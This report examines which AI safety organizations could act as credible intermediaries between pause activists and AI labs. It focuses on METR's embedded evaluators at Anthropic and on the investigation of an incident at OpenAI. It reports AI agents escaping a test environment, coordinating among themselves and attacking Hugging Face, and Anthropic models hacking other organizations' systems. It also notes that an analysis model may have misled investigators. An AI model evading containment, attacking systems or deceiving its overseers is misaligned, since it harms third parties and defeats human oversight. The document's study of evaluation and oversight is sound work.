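# Which AI safety organizations labs and governments could accept as moderate intermediaries

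## What an intermediary needs in order to be accepted and useful

A handful of companies known as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Critics of the labs worry that these models could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, but disagree about how much restraint to ask for. Pause activists, in groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI, publicly demand a halt to the development of more capable AI. Moderate organizations ask for less and work through research, negotiation or law-making. "Moderate" describes their demands and methods, and a moderate may think the danger is as great as any protester does.

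Pause activists seldom negotiate with the companies and officials they press. For their pressure to lead to restraint, someone else usually has to present a smaller demand. An intermediary is an organization that carries demands, findings or offers between those who want restraint and the labs or governments that could grant it. The candidates include nonprofits that test AI models, commercial auditors, policy think tanks, groups that lobby for AI laws, and people who organize joint statements by experts.

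### Why pressure can come to nothing

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, by Baron and Diermeier, describes an activist campaign against a company as a demand, a promised reward if the company meets the demand, and a threat of harm if it refuses. A campaign for a pause has the demand and some of the threat, but its reward is weak. If a lab delays one model by three months, campaigners who want a halt have no reason to stop protesting, so the lab loses time and still faces the protest. Some organization has to be able to accept the smaller concession, which means saying in advance what would count, checking whether the lab did it, and reporting the result credibly to officials and the public. Without such an organization, protest puts pressure on the lab but gives it no way to relieve that pressure short of a halt.

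Economists who study campaigns against companies call this role the cooperative activist. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) distinguishes cooperative activists, who bring a firm expertise or outside legitimacy, from confrontational activists, who threaten it with a harmful campaign. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) gives the example of Walmart, which began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005. Two years later, the Fund opened an office in Bentonville, Arkansas, to work more closely with the company. Walmart gained expertise, a better reputation and some protection from more confrontational environmental groups.

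Pressure sometimes works without a cooperative partner. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup over the infrastructure projects it financed, and Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in setting up the Equator Principles, a set of standards for project finance. Baron, Neale and Rao report that 80 banks in 34 countries followed them a decade later. But the case for an intermediary is stronger in AI than it was in banking, because Citigroup could adopt standards and keep lending, while a lab that stops developing more capable models gives up much of what its investors pay for.

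Activists can also change how labs and officials see the moderates. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines these effects as the benefit or damage that the actions of a movement's radical groups bring to the reputation and effectiveness of its moderate ones. According to Morgan's review, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), Haines was the first to study the effect systematically, in the American civil rights and Black Power movements, and in a 1988 book he measured it by the money that organizations received from outside. Freeman had already written of a radical flank in the women's liberation movement in 1975, as Chenoweth and Schock note in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015). Radicals may help moderates by making them look less threatening to those in power, or hurt them by discrediting everyone on their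 side. In Haines's account, outside audiences decide who is radical by judging how legitimate a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics are.

### Credibility, distance and delivery

Credibility is one of three tests of whether an organization could do an intermediary's work. The best evidence of it is whether labs give the organization access to their models, documents and staff, and whether officials consult it, appoint its people or fund it. For example, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley.

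Credibility does not guarantee access, however. Baron, Neale and Rao describe a survey in which GreenBiz, a publisher on sustainable business, asked a panel of firms about the credibility and influence of campaigning nonprofits. The Rainforest Action Network earned a middling score for credibility, but its aggressive campaigns put it in a group that GreenBiz called "The Uninvited". The World Resources Institute matched the most trusted partners on credibility but fell somewhat short of them on influence. In AI, access without credibility is more worrying, since a lab might give an organization access precisely because it will cause no trouble. An intermediary with access therefore also needs some standing among people the lab does not control.

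Distance is how separate an organization's demands, methods, staff and funders are from those of pause activists. Chenoweth and Schock find three criteria in the literature for telling radicals from moderates: how they act, how much change they seek, and their rhetoric and willingness to compromise. These criteria can conflict. A group that only writes polite letters to legislators, but demands a worldwide halt and will accept nothing less, is moderate in its methods but radical by the other two criteria.

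Staff and funders belong in the test because audiences draw conclusions from them. An official who dismisses pause activists as "doomers", a mostly pejorative name for people who think AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, may apply the name to anyone who shares their donors. This suspicion has some basis. In Baron, Neale and Rao's model, a moderate group gets more out of companies when the radicals are more aggressive, so it has a motive to help fund them. If it cares about what both groups achieve, it covers half the cost of the radicals' campaign. Shared donors are also common. The Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network in 2013 and over $100,000 each to the Environmental Defense Fund and Greenpeace. A shared funder doesn't prove that groups are coordinating, but it gives a lab reason to ask whether they are.

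Moderate groups can benefit from distancing themselves from radicals. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) reports that conflict between groups in the Texas women's movement, which campaigned for an equal rights amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, helped activists by fueling a radical flank effect. As Chenoweth and Schock summarize it, the conflict let moderate factions publicly disown the radicals and then appeal to political elites. The benefit seems to depend on timing; *Waves of Contention*, a study of relations among movement organizations, links it to periods without state repression, after concessions or after the peak of activism. The study also describes moderates as the bridge between a movement's radical and conservative flanks, a role that requires contact with both. If activists will not talk to an organization, it cannot tell a lab which concessions they would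 notice.

Delivery is the restraint that followed from the organization's work. Restraint here means something that a lab does or forgoes for safety at a cost to itself, and it comes in four grades:

- Disclosure: the lab releases facts about its models or practices that it would rather have kept to itself.
- Repaired safeguards: the lab fixes a weakness, for instance a trick that gets a model to help with a forbidden task.
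- Delayed release: the lab holds back a finished model, forgoes the revenue and risks losing ground to a competitor.
- Halted training: the lab stops building a more capable model, for a time or for good.

The order is rough, since a two-week halt in training could well cost a lab less than a three-month delay to its main product. The list leaves out access, funding and attention. Chenoweth and Schock criticize earlier research, including Haines's, for treating money and support as a movement's final results. It is easy to make the same mistake with an evaluator that has just moved into an office at a lab, by counting its access as a result.

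"Followed from" is harder to define. A change that comes after a report is weak evidence that the report caused it. The lab may have planned the change already, or a security incident may have prompted both the change and the invitation to the outside body. Labs also choose when to let evaluators in, and may do so when they already intend to act. When METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety and security steps within weeks. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. The new steps may have resulted more from that commitment than from METR's report.

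The protest data that Chenoweth and Schock use set a stricter standard, under which a campaign succeeds only if it reaches all its stated goals within a year of its peak and the outcome probably would not have happened without it. The most persuasive evidence that a report changed what a lab did would be an internal plan from before the report that lacks the change, or a fix so specific to one finding that little else could explain it. A lab's thanks to its evaluator are weaker evidence, because the lab benefits from seeming responsive.

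### What an intermediary can promise

Delivery can also mean getting critics to ease their pressure on a lab, which the lab may want in exchange for holding back. An intermediary that does not control the activists cannot promise this, and no one person could sign on their behalf. PauseAI and PauseAI US are distinct organizations with different leaders and approaches, as da Rui and Fournes point out in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, and Stop AI is a third group. If one of them agreed to stop, the others could carry on, and dissatisfied members could start a new group.

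Companies in other industries have worked with one activist group and still been targeted by others. PETA, the animal rights group, worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years. In 2004, during that truce, the far more radical Animal Rights Militia attacked two McDonald's outlets in California. Walmart's work with the Environmental Defense Fund did not stop union-backed campaigners, who objected to its labor practices. Baron, Neale and Rao conclude that moderate confrontational groups may back off after a deal, while more radical ones may not.

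The activists may also see no reason to ease off. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a civic movement may make efforts to govern AI significantly more likely to succeed, and anyone who believes this will take a lab's first concession as a sign that pressure works. An intermediary has mixed motives too. By Baron's account, companies compete harder to work with a cooperative activist when the confrontational threat is greater, so an intermediary that got the activists to ease off would have less leverage in its next negotiation.

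An intermediary can promise only its own conduct. It can publish a finding, tell a legislative committee that a lab kept its word, or refuse to say so. Whether that is worth a concession to the lab depends on how much of the lab's trouble comes from people who listen to the intermediary.

### A worked bargain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab would lose 4 units by making a concession, such as delaying a release. Without a deal, it expects to lose 10 units from protest, regulation and public distrust combined. With a deal, it expects to lose 7 from those sources. The deal reduces these losses by 3, which is less than the 4 lost through the concession, so the lab refuses. If the intermediary has enough public credibility to bring the expected losses under a deal down to 5, the reduction grows to 5, which is more than 4, and the lab accepts. The table shows one possible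 breakdown of these losses.

| | No deal | Deal through a little-trusted intermediary | Deal through a credible intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Regulation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Distrust | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected losses | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Cost of the concession | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total cost to the lab | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The protest line is the same in every column because the intermediary cannot call off the activists. The lab still accepts because a credible deal calms legislators and the public. If protest doubled from 3 to 6 and nothing else changed, every total would rise by 3 and the lab would make the same choice. Protest that continues whatever the lab does gives the lab no reason to concede. It affects the bargain only when it alarms people whom a credible deal could reassure, such as lawmakers, customers or the lab's own staff. The example also shows the limit of what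 any intermediary can obtain. If halting training meant a loss of 12 for the lab, it would refuse even a deal that removed all 10 of its other expected losses.

The intermediary is valuable to the lab because of the drop from 7 to 5, which depends on the intermediary's independence. If the lab pays the intermediary, edits its reports and can dismiss it at will, officials will suspect that it would have praised the lab whatever it found, and they will learn nothing from its praise. Expected losses then return to 7 and the total rises to 11, so the lab has no reason to make the concession. If losses fall in proportion to the share of the audience that trusts the intermediary, the lab accepts only when that share is above one half.

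A lab therefore gains from softening any single report but loses if people learn that it can. Trust matters more when readers cannot see the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful for its conclusions in November 2026, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

Baron, Neale and Rao model a related bargain. Two activists, one cooperative and one confrontational, both want better privacy on the internet. Two firms each make a single offer, at the same time, to the cooperative activist, which can work with only one of them. The chosen firm adopts a privacy policy as strong as its offer, receives a reward *r* and escapes attack. The confrontational activist then attacks the other firm, which concedes an amount equal to the harm *h* that the campaign threatens. A chosen firm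 that offered *x* ends up with *r* − *x*, and a rejected firm ends up with −*h*. If the cooperative activist has no favorite, each firm raises its offer until the two outcomes are equally good, which happens at *x* = *r* + *h*. A greater threat from the confrontational activist therefore increases what the cooperative activist can extract, even though the cooperative activist threatens nobody.

Several of these assumptions fit AI poorly. The firms bid so high because only one can win, but an evaluator can work with several labs, and a lab that doesn't have to compete for an evaluator could offer much less. A privacy policy can be made as strong or weak as needed, while a demand for a halt leaves little to adjust. The model also assumes that the partnership protects the chosen firm completely, which no AI intermediary could arrange, and so it leaves out the question of the intermediary's independence.

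Favoritism bears on independence because a firm that the cooperative activist prefers can offer less and still expect to win. In simulated rounds based on participants' choices in an online experiment, the firm that already had a basic privacy policy made the lower offer on average, and the activist still chose it about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, an intermediary that thinks well of a lab because of the lab's reputation for caution may settle for a smaller concession than it could have gotten.

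## METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) more internal access than it has given any other outside evaluator. According to Business Standard, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the organization in 2022. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR's *Updates* record that the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the Center, and by December it was becoming a separate nonprofit with its present name.

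At first, METR had little power to check a lab. OpenAI gave it early versions of GPT-4, but METR could not train them further and had no access to the version that OpenAI released. METR later asked people not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release. An evaluator working under those terms cannot act as an intermediary, because it cannot report its findings to anyone outside the lab.

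METR's researchers test what AI agents, models that carry out many steps without a person directing each one, can do. They check whether an agent can write software, break into computers, acquire resources, copy itself or undermine the test. METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR also investigates incidents, and in 2026 it worked with Redwood Research on one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

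None of this work involves asking labs to stop developing AI. In 2023 METR described responsible scaling policies, under which a lab adds safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability, and explained why it found them promising. Its demands and methods are very different from those of pause activists, although activists can also use its measurements of rapid progress.

Donors pay for METR's work. ETV Bharat reports that METR accepts no compensation from labs, but that they give it access and free tokens, the units labs use to measure model usage. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* annualizes this to $142 million, which assumes that donors will commit as much again in the next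 six months. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money. It had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

### Amodei's pledge

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much larger role for evaluators like METR. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. Labs increasingly use AI to build its own successors, which could make progress even faster, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone well beyond their assigned task. Amodei thought that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents behaving this way could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions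 of dollars in damage. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but did not ask for a halt.

Amodei wanted every leading lab to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and he named METR as an example. The evaluators would check that the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do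 the same. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

The plan puts evaluators first because its other steps depend on them. A lab that slows down loses ground unless its competitors slow down too, and it cannot see what they are doing. Evaluators inside each lab could confirm that every lab was keeping an agreement, without passing secrets between labs. METR would then be an intermediary between labs as well as between labs and their critics.

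METR and Anthropic were already working together when the essay appeared. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) describes an eight-week agreement, also announced in September, for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organizations' systems.

### The terms of October 15

Anthropic announced its first embedded team, six METR employees, on October 15. They received company laptops, and Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR's other employees are excluded from the work.

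METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks Anthropic had good reason for them, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This discourages Anthropic from abusing its right to redact. If Anthropic hid an embarrassing finding by calling it a detail of architecture, METR could publicly disagree, and people who trust METR might imagine something worse than the finding.

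Anthropic has been building a three-tier system of evaluators since 2025, and METR is the only one in the top tier. In the lowest tier, organizations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the top tier as adding access close to that of Anthropic's employees. The consulting firm Accenture also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Hugging Face is among the organizations in early talks.

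A favorable review from the lowest tier is weak evidence of safety, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable one and the public might never have known. The lowest tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. Infobae lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for outside evaluators of the most advanced models:

- enough expertise to notice when a test fails, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned
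- financial and operational independence from the lab
- enough access to see how the lab trained its models and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish without prior restrictions

An evaluator that needs permission to publish does not meet the last condition. METR itself did not meet the last two when it tested GPT-4.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks. The evaluators and examiners both work on the premises and see internal records, but their powers differ. The table compares METR's team with bank examiners in the United States.

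| | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A public agency, such as the Federal Reserve | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| Who can remove them | The agency | METR, and apparently Anthropic |
| What they can order | Their agency can make a bank stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers | Nothing |
| What they can publish | Very little, since the law keeps their findings confidential | Their own assessments, minus any redactions |
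| Who pays for them | In the case of national banks, mostly the banks, through compulsory fees | METR's donors |

The most damaging difference is who can remove them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay came out a month before the October terms, but neither CNA's nor Infobae's account of those terms mentions a minimum period or a penalty for ending the arrangement early. METR has some protection because Anthropic would embarrass itself by sending METR away after a critical report. That protection is weakest when METR's findings are most damaging, because Anthropic could then decide that removing METR is worth the embarrassment.

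METR also has no power to stop anything. If its team found a dangerous training run, it could warn Anthropic's managers and publish an assessment, but the run could continue in the meantime. Amodei gives evaluators the duties of verifying, reporting and helping assess, and does not claim that they can stop a run.

METR's position is better than a bank examiner's in that it can tell the public what it finds and takes no fee from the company it examines. The fee matters less than one might expect, because a bank examiner's independence comes mainly from the law. Banks help pay for their own supervision, but they cannot refuse to pay or dismiss an examiner who displeases them. METR has no legal right to stay at the lab.

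"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He welcomed the access, but expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's internal reviews, training documents and incident reports, and to leave some of them unread. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Krell would judge the program by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

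METR could not easily repeat the arrangement across the industry. Its six embedded employees make up about a sixth of its reported staff. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an agreement with the White House that commits them to independent reviews. Sending six people to each company would require 36, slightly more than METR's entire reported staff.

Someone other than Anthropic's management could choose the evaluator. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it did not and thought it should next time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely,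 but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. If Karpf is right, a better contract with METR would not solve the problem, because Anthropic would still have written it.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's most striking finding about Anthropic came from a study, published on November 5, 2026, of how quickly the company was developing AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the study began well before the embedded program and was separate from it. It is therefore evidence of what METR can learn with deep access, but not much evidence of how the October terms work in practice.

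Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of its models' progress. METR also interviewed Anthropic employees and read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a hypothetical case, scores that had been rising by 10 points a year would now rise by 20, which would not make the new model twice as capable. METR warned that it might be overstating the change, because the acceleration might not extend to other kinds of tasks.

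To find the cause, METR divided progress among the computing power used in training, the data and the algorithms, and estimated how much each had contributed to the acceleration. It was confident that training compute was not responsible. Compute can keep growing without causing an acceleration if it grows no faster than before. METR's best guess was that much of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI to improve AI. This is the least certain step, because excluding training compute still leaves other possible causes, such as more researchers or better data.

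Anthropic had given a figure in August that sounded lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compared this year's pace with last year's and counted every cause, while Anthropic compared its current pace with what it would be without AI. If AI gave no help a year ago but now makes research 1.5 times as fast, and extra staff and experiments multiply the pace by another 1.33, the overall pace doubles even though AI alone has not doubled it. METR nevertheless said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

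METR also found no convincing evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would significantly slow Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. It added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed something. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

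The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and the redactions also limited how much of its more detailed estimates METR could publish. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

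The roadmap argument deserves some weight, because a report that taught every lab how to accelerate would undermine efforts to slow the industry down. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material would have helped a competitor, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in removing it either way. The October categories, as CNA lists them, should make it harder for Anthropic to redact so much. An explanation of why research is speeding up is neither customer data nor privileged advice, and only some of it would concern model architecture. If a future report by the embedded team has similar gaps, the categories allow more redaction than their wording suggests.

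### Whether Anthropic held back

METR's work has led to disclosure, the mildest form of restraint. The November study gave the public an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace, along with METR's view that the company's own account understates it. Anthropic would probably have preferred to keep some of this private, although McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

An earlier review may have changed what Anthropic published. In May, METR (2026) posted two versions of its review of the company's February report on the risk of AI automating its own development. METR wrote the second version expecting Anthropic to revise the public report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the additional evidence Anthropic had shared, including an internal review of the report and results from monitoring for signs of acceleration. This exchange is some of the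 better evidence of influence, because the changes concerned the same text METR had reviewed. But it affected how Anthropic described a risk, which is much easier than reducing the risk.

There is less evidence for the more demanding grades. McCandlish promised new safety steps and a report on the company's own analysis, but did not promise to delay a release or halt training. Anthropic's spending also seems inconsistent with restraint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft federal AI bill, about $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Calvin also objects to the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which gave up unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. METR had recommended policies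 of this type in 2023, so on this point the restraint it favored has weakened.

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly choices, such as delaying a model called Mythos, aggressively filtering out dangerous biological material and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount. METR is not on the list. In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily to meet them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind these efforts. He argues that Anthropic tries to set an example by building the most advanced AI responsibly, but can do so only by racing, which encourages other labs to race too.

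The November figure does not show that Amodei broke his pledge, because it compares Anthropic's pace with that of a year earlier, and less than eight weeks separated his essay from METR's study. If Anthropic is slowing down, METR should be able to detect it by repeating the measurement. A figure that kept rising through 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the pledge.

### The dispute over METR's independence

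Amodei's endorsement made METR a target within days. On September 15, the New York Post published the most widely repeated attack, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026). Barrabi traced METR's roots to leading figures in effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that has funded and staffed much AI safety work. He also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur who supported the movement and invested early in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic gives no reason to doubt METR's findings, but the personal ties are more relevant.

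The Blaze, drawing on the Post, reports that Paul Christiano led the Alignment Research Center when METR emerged from it, and that he had been Amodei's housemate and OpenAI colleague. Barnes had close ties to effective altruism as a student. Amodei's sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder linked to effective altruism.

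METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some lab employees. Gyges credits METR for its candor but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic under the same rules.

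That standard is reasonable for an auditor whose signature lets investors rely on a company's accounts. It would be harder to meet in AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked, studied or lived together. METR already struggles to hire, and a strict rule would leave it with fewer candidates. Scarcity explains the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Even the best available evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a friend, so a lab's critics have good reason to discount the evaluator's reassurances.

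Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made a more sweeping accusation about money in a September 14 post on X (Bass, 2026). Protos reports that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views. Bass claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, that the foundation funds most of the organizations around Anthropic, and that METR therefore cannot afford to let Anthropic fail. He even says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. Protos says it did not evaluate whether his account is true.

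Some of these financial ties are documented. Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Moskovitz confirms that all their shares are in their foundation and says he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving, whose founding partner is Good Ventures, gave $3.7 million in two direct grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Bass accuses the center of spreading alarm about AI. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says donors do not control its reporting.

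Bass's larger figures are less certain. His $7.7 billion for the stake matches 0.8 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, but Forbes gave 0.8 percent as the maximum size of the donated holding, so $7.7 billion is the most it could be worth at that valuation. He also says the shares make up the majority of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories, so it does not list Anthropic by name. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the shares did not literally go to his organization.

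The link to METR is the weakest part. Protos repeats the claim that Good Ventures and Coefficient support METR but gives no amount, so readers can't judge how much METR would lose if Anthropic's value fell. METR says it takes no money from labs, which contradicts the payroll claim. If Bass were right about the donors, METR would depend on people who own Anthropic shares, which is a conflict of interest but a less direct one than a salary from Anthropic.

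METR says it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company. Its conflict policy also says that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", which is an aim and doesn't show how broad its funding is now. The policy doesn't remove METR's dependence on the labs for access to models and data, which it needs to do its work and only they can provide. A nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic may still worry about losing that access.

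The best reply to the charge of capture is what METR has published about Anthropic. It said that the company's August report understated the acceleration, and it complained in public about the redactions while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares later that month. This shows that METR will accept some friction with its host, but it is an imperfect test because investors may welcome news that a company is developing AI faster. METR has also reassured people about Anthropic. In October, according to Mowshowitz, it questioned the methods of the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A harder test would be publishing, over Anthropic's objections, a finding that made the company delay a profitable model.

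### Testimony to the Senate

Despite the attacks on METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the U.S. Senate on September 30, two weeks after the Post's article. He discussed the attack on Hugging Face, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and ways to anticipate further incidents.

METR had already responded to government requests for comment on AI accountability in 2023 and on several proposed standards and reporting rules in 2024. In 2025 it sent the White House's science office suggestions for the administration's AI plan. Anyone can answer a public request for comment, so these submissions are weak evidence of METR's standing. Senate testimony is better evidence, because committees usually choose whom they hear. Painter could also give lawmakers evidence that most outside experts lacked, because METR had itself investigated the Hugging Face incident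 through its access at a lab.

Painter has said that METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". But METR has no legal duty to the public comparable to a bank regulator's, and testimony does not create one. Congress could give embedded evaluators a right to remain inside a lab and give a regulator the power to act on their warnings. Until it does, METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

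## Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR at OpenAI

OpenAI brought outside investigators into its offices in July 2026, well before METR's team moved into Anthropic. During a cybersecurity test that month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realize its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

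### Six days on site

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation of the agents' behavior. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt as a contractor. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their developers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a planned two-day visit grew to three visits over six days. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set. By tracing a random sample of messages, they estimated that this set held slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message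 board. If the investigators had published after two days, they would have relied on the sample OpenAI chose.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI had requested one of the questions, which asked whether the test itself contributed to the bad behavior. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved. They had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. This OpenAI model accounted for about 5 percent of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

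The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. For instance, it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. They were able to state at the top of the published report that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. These terms were better than the ones METR had accepted in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. At the time, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR took no payment for the July investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

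Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they did not want to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their choices while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to choose gentler wording even if the lab doesn't ask for it.

### A review that led to repairs

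OpenAI published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigators' work, and put more effort into safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, growing faster after the incident. The incident alone could explain the faster growth, since OpenAI had reason to spend more on safety whatever the investigators wrote.

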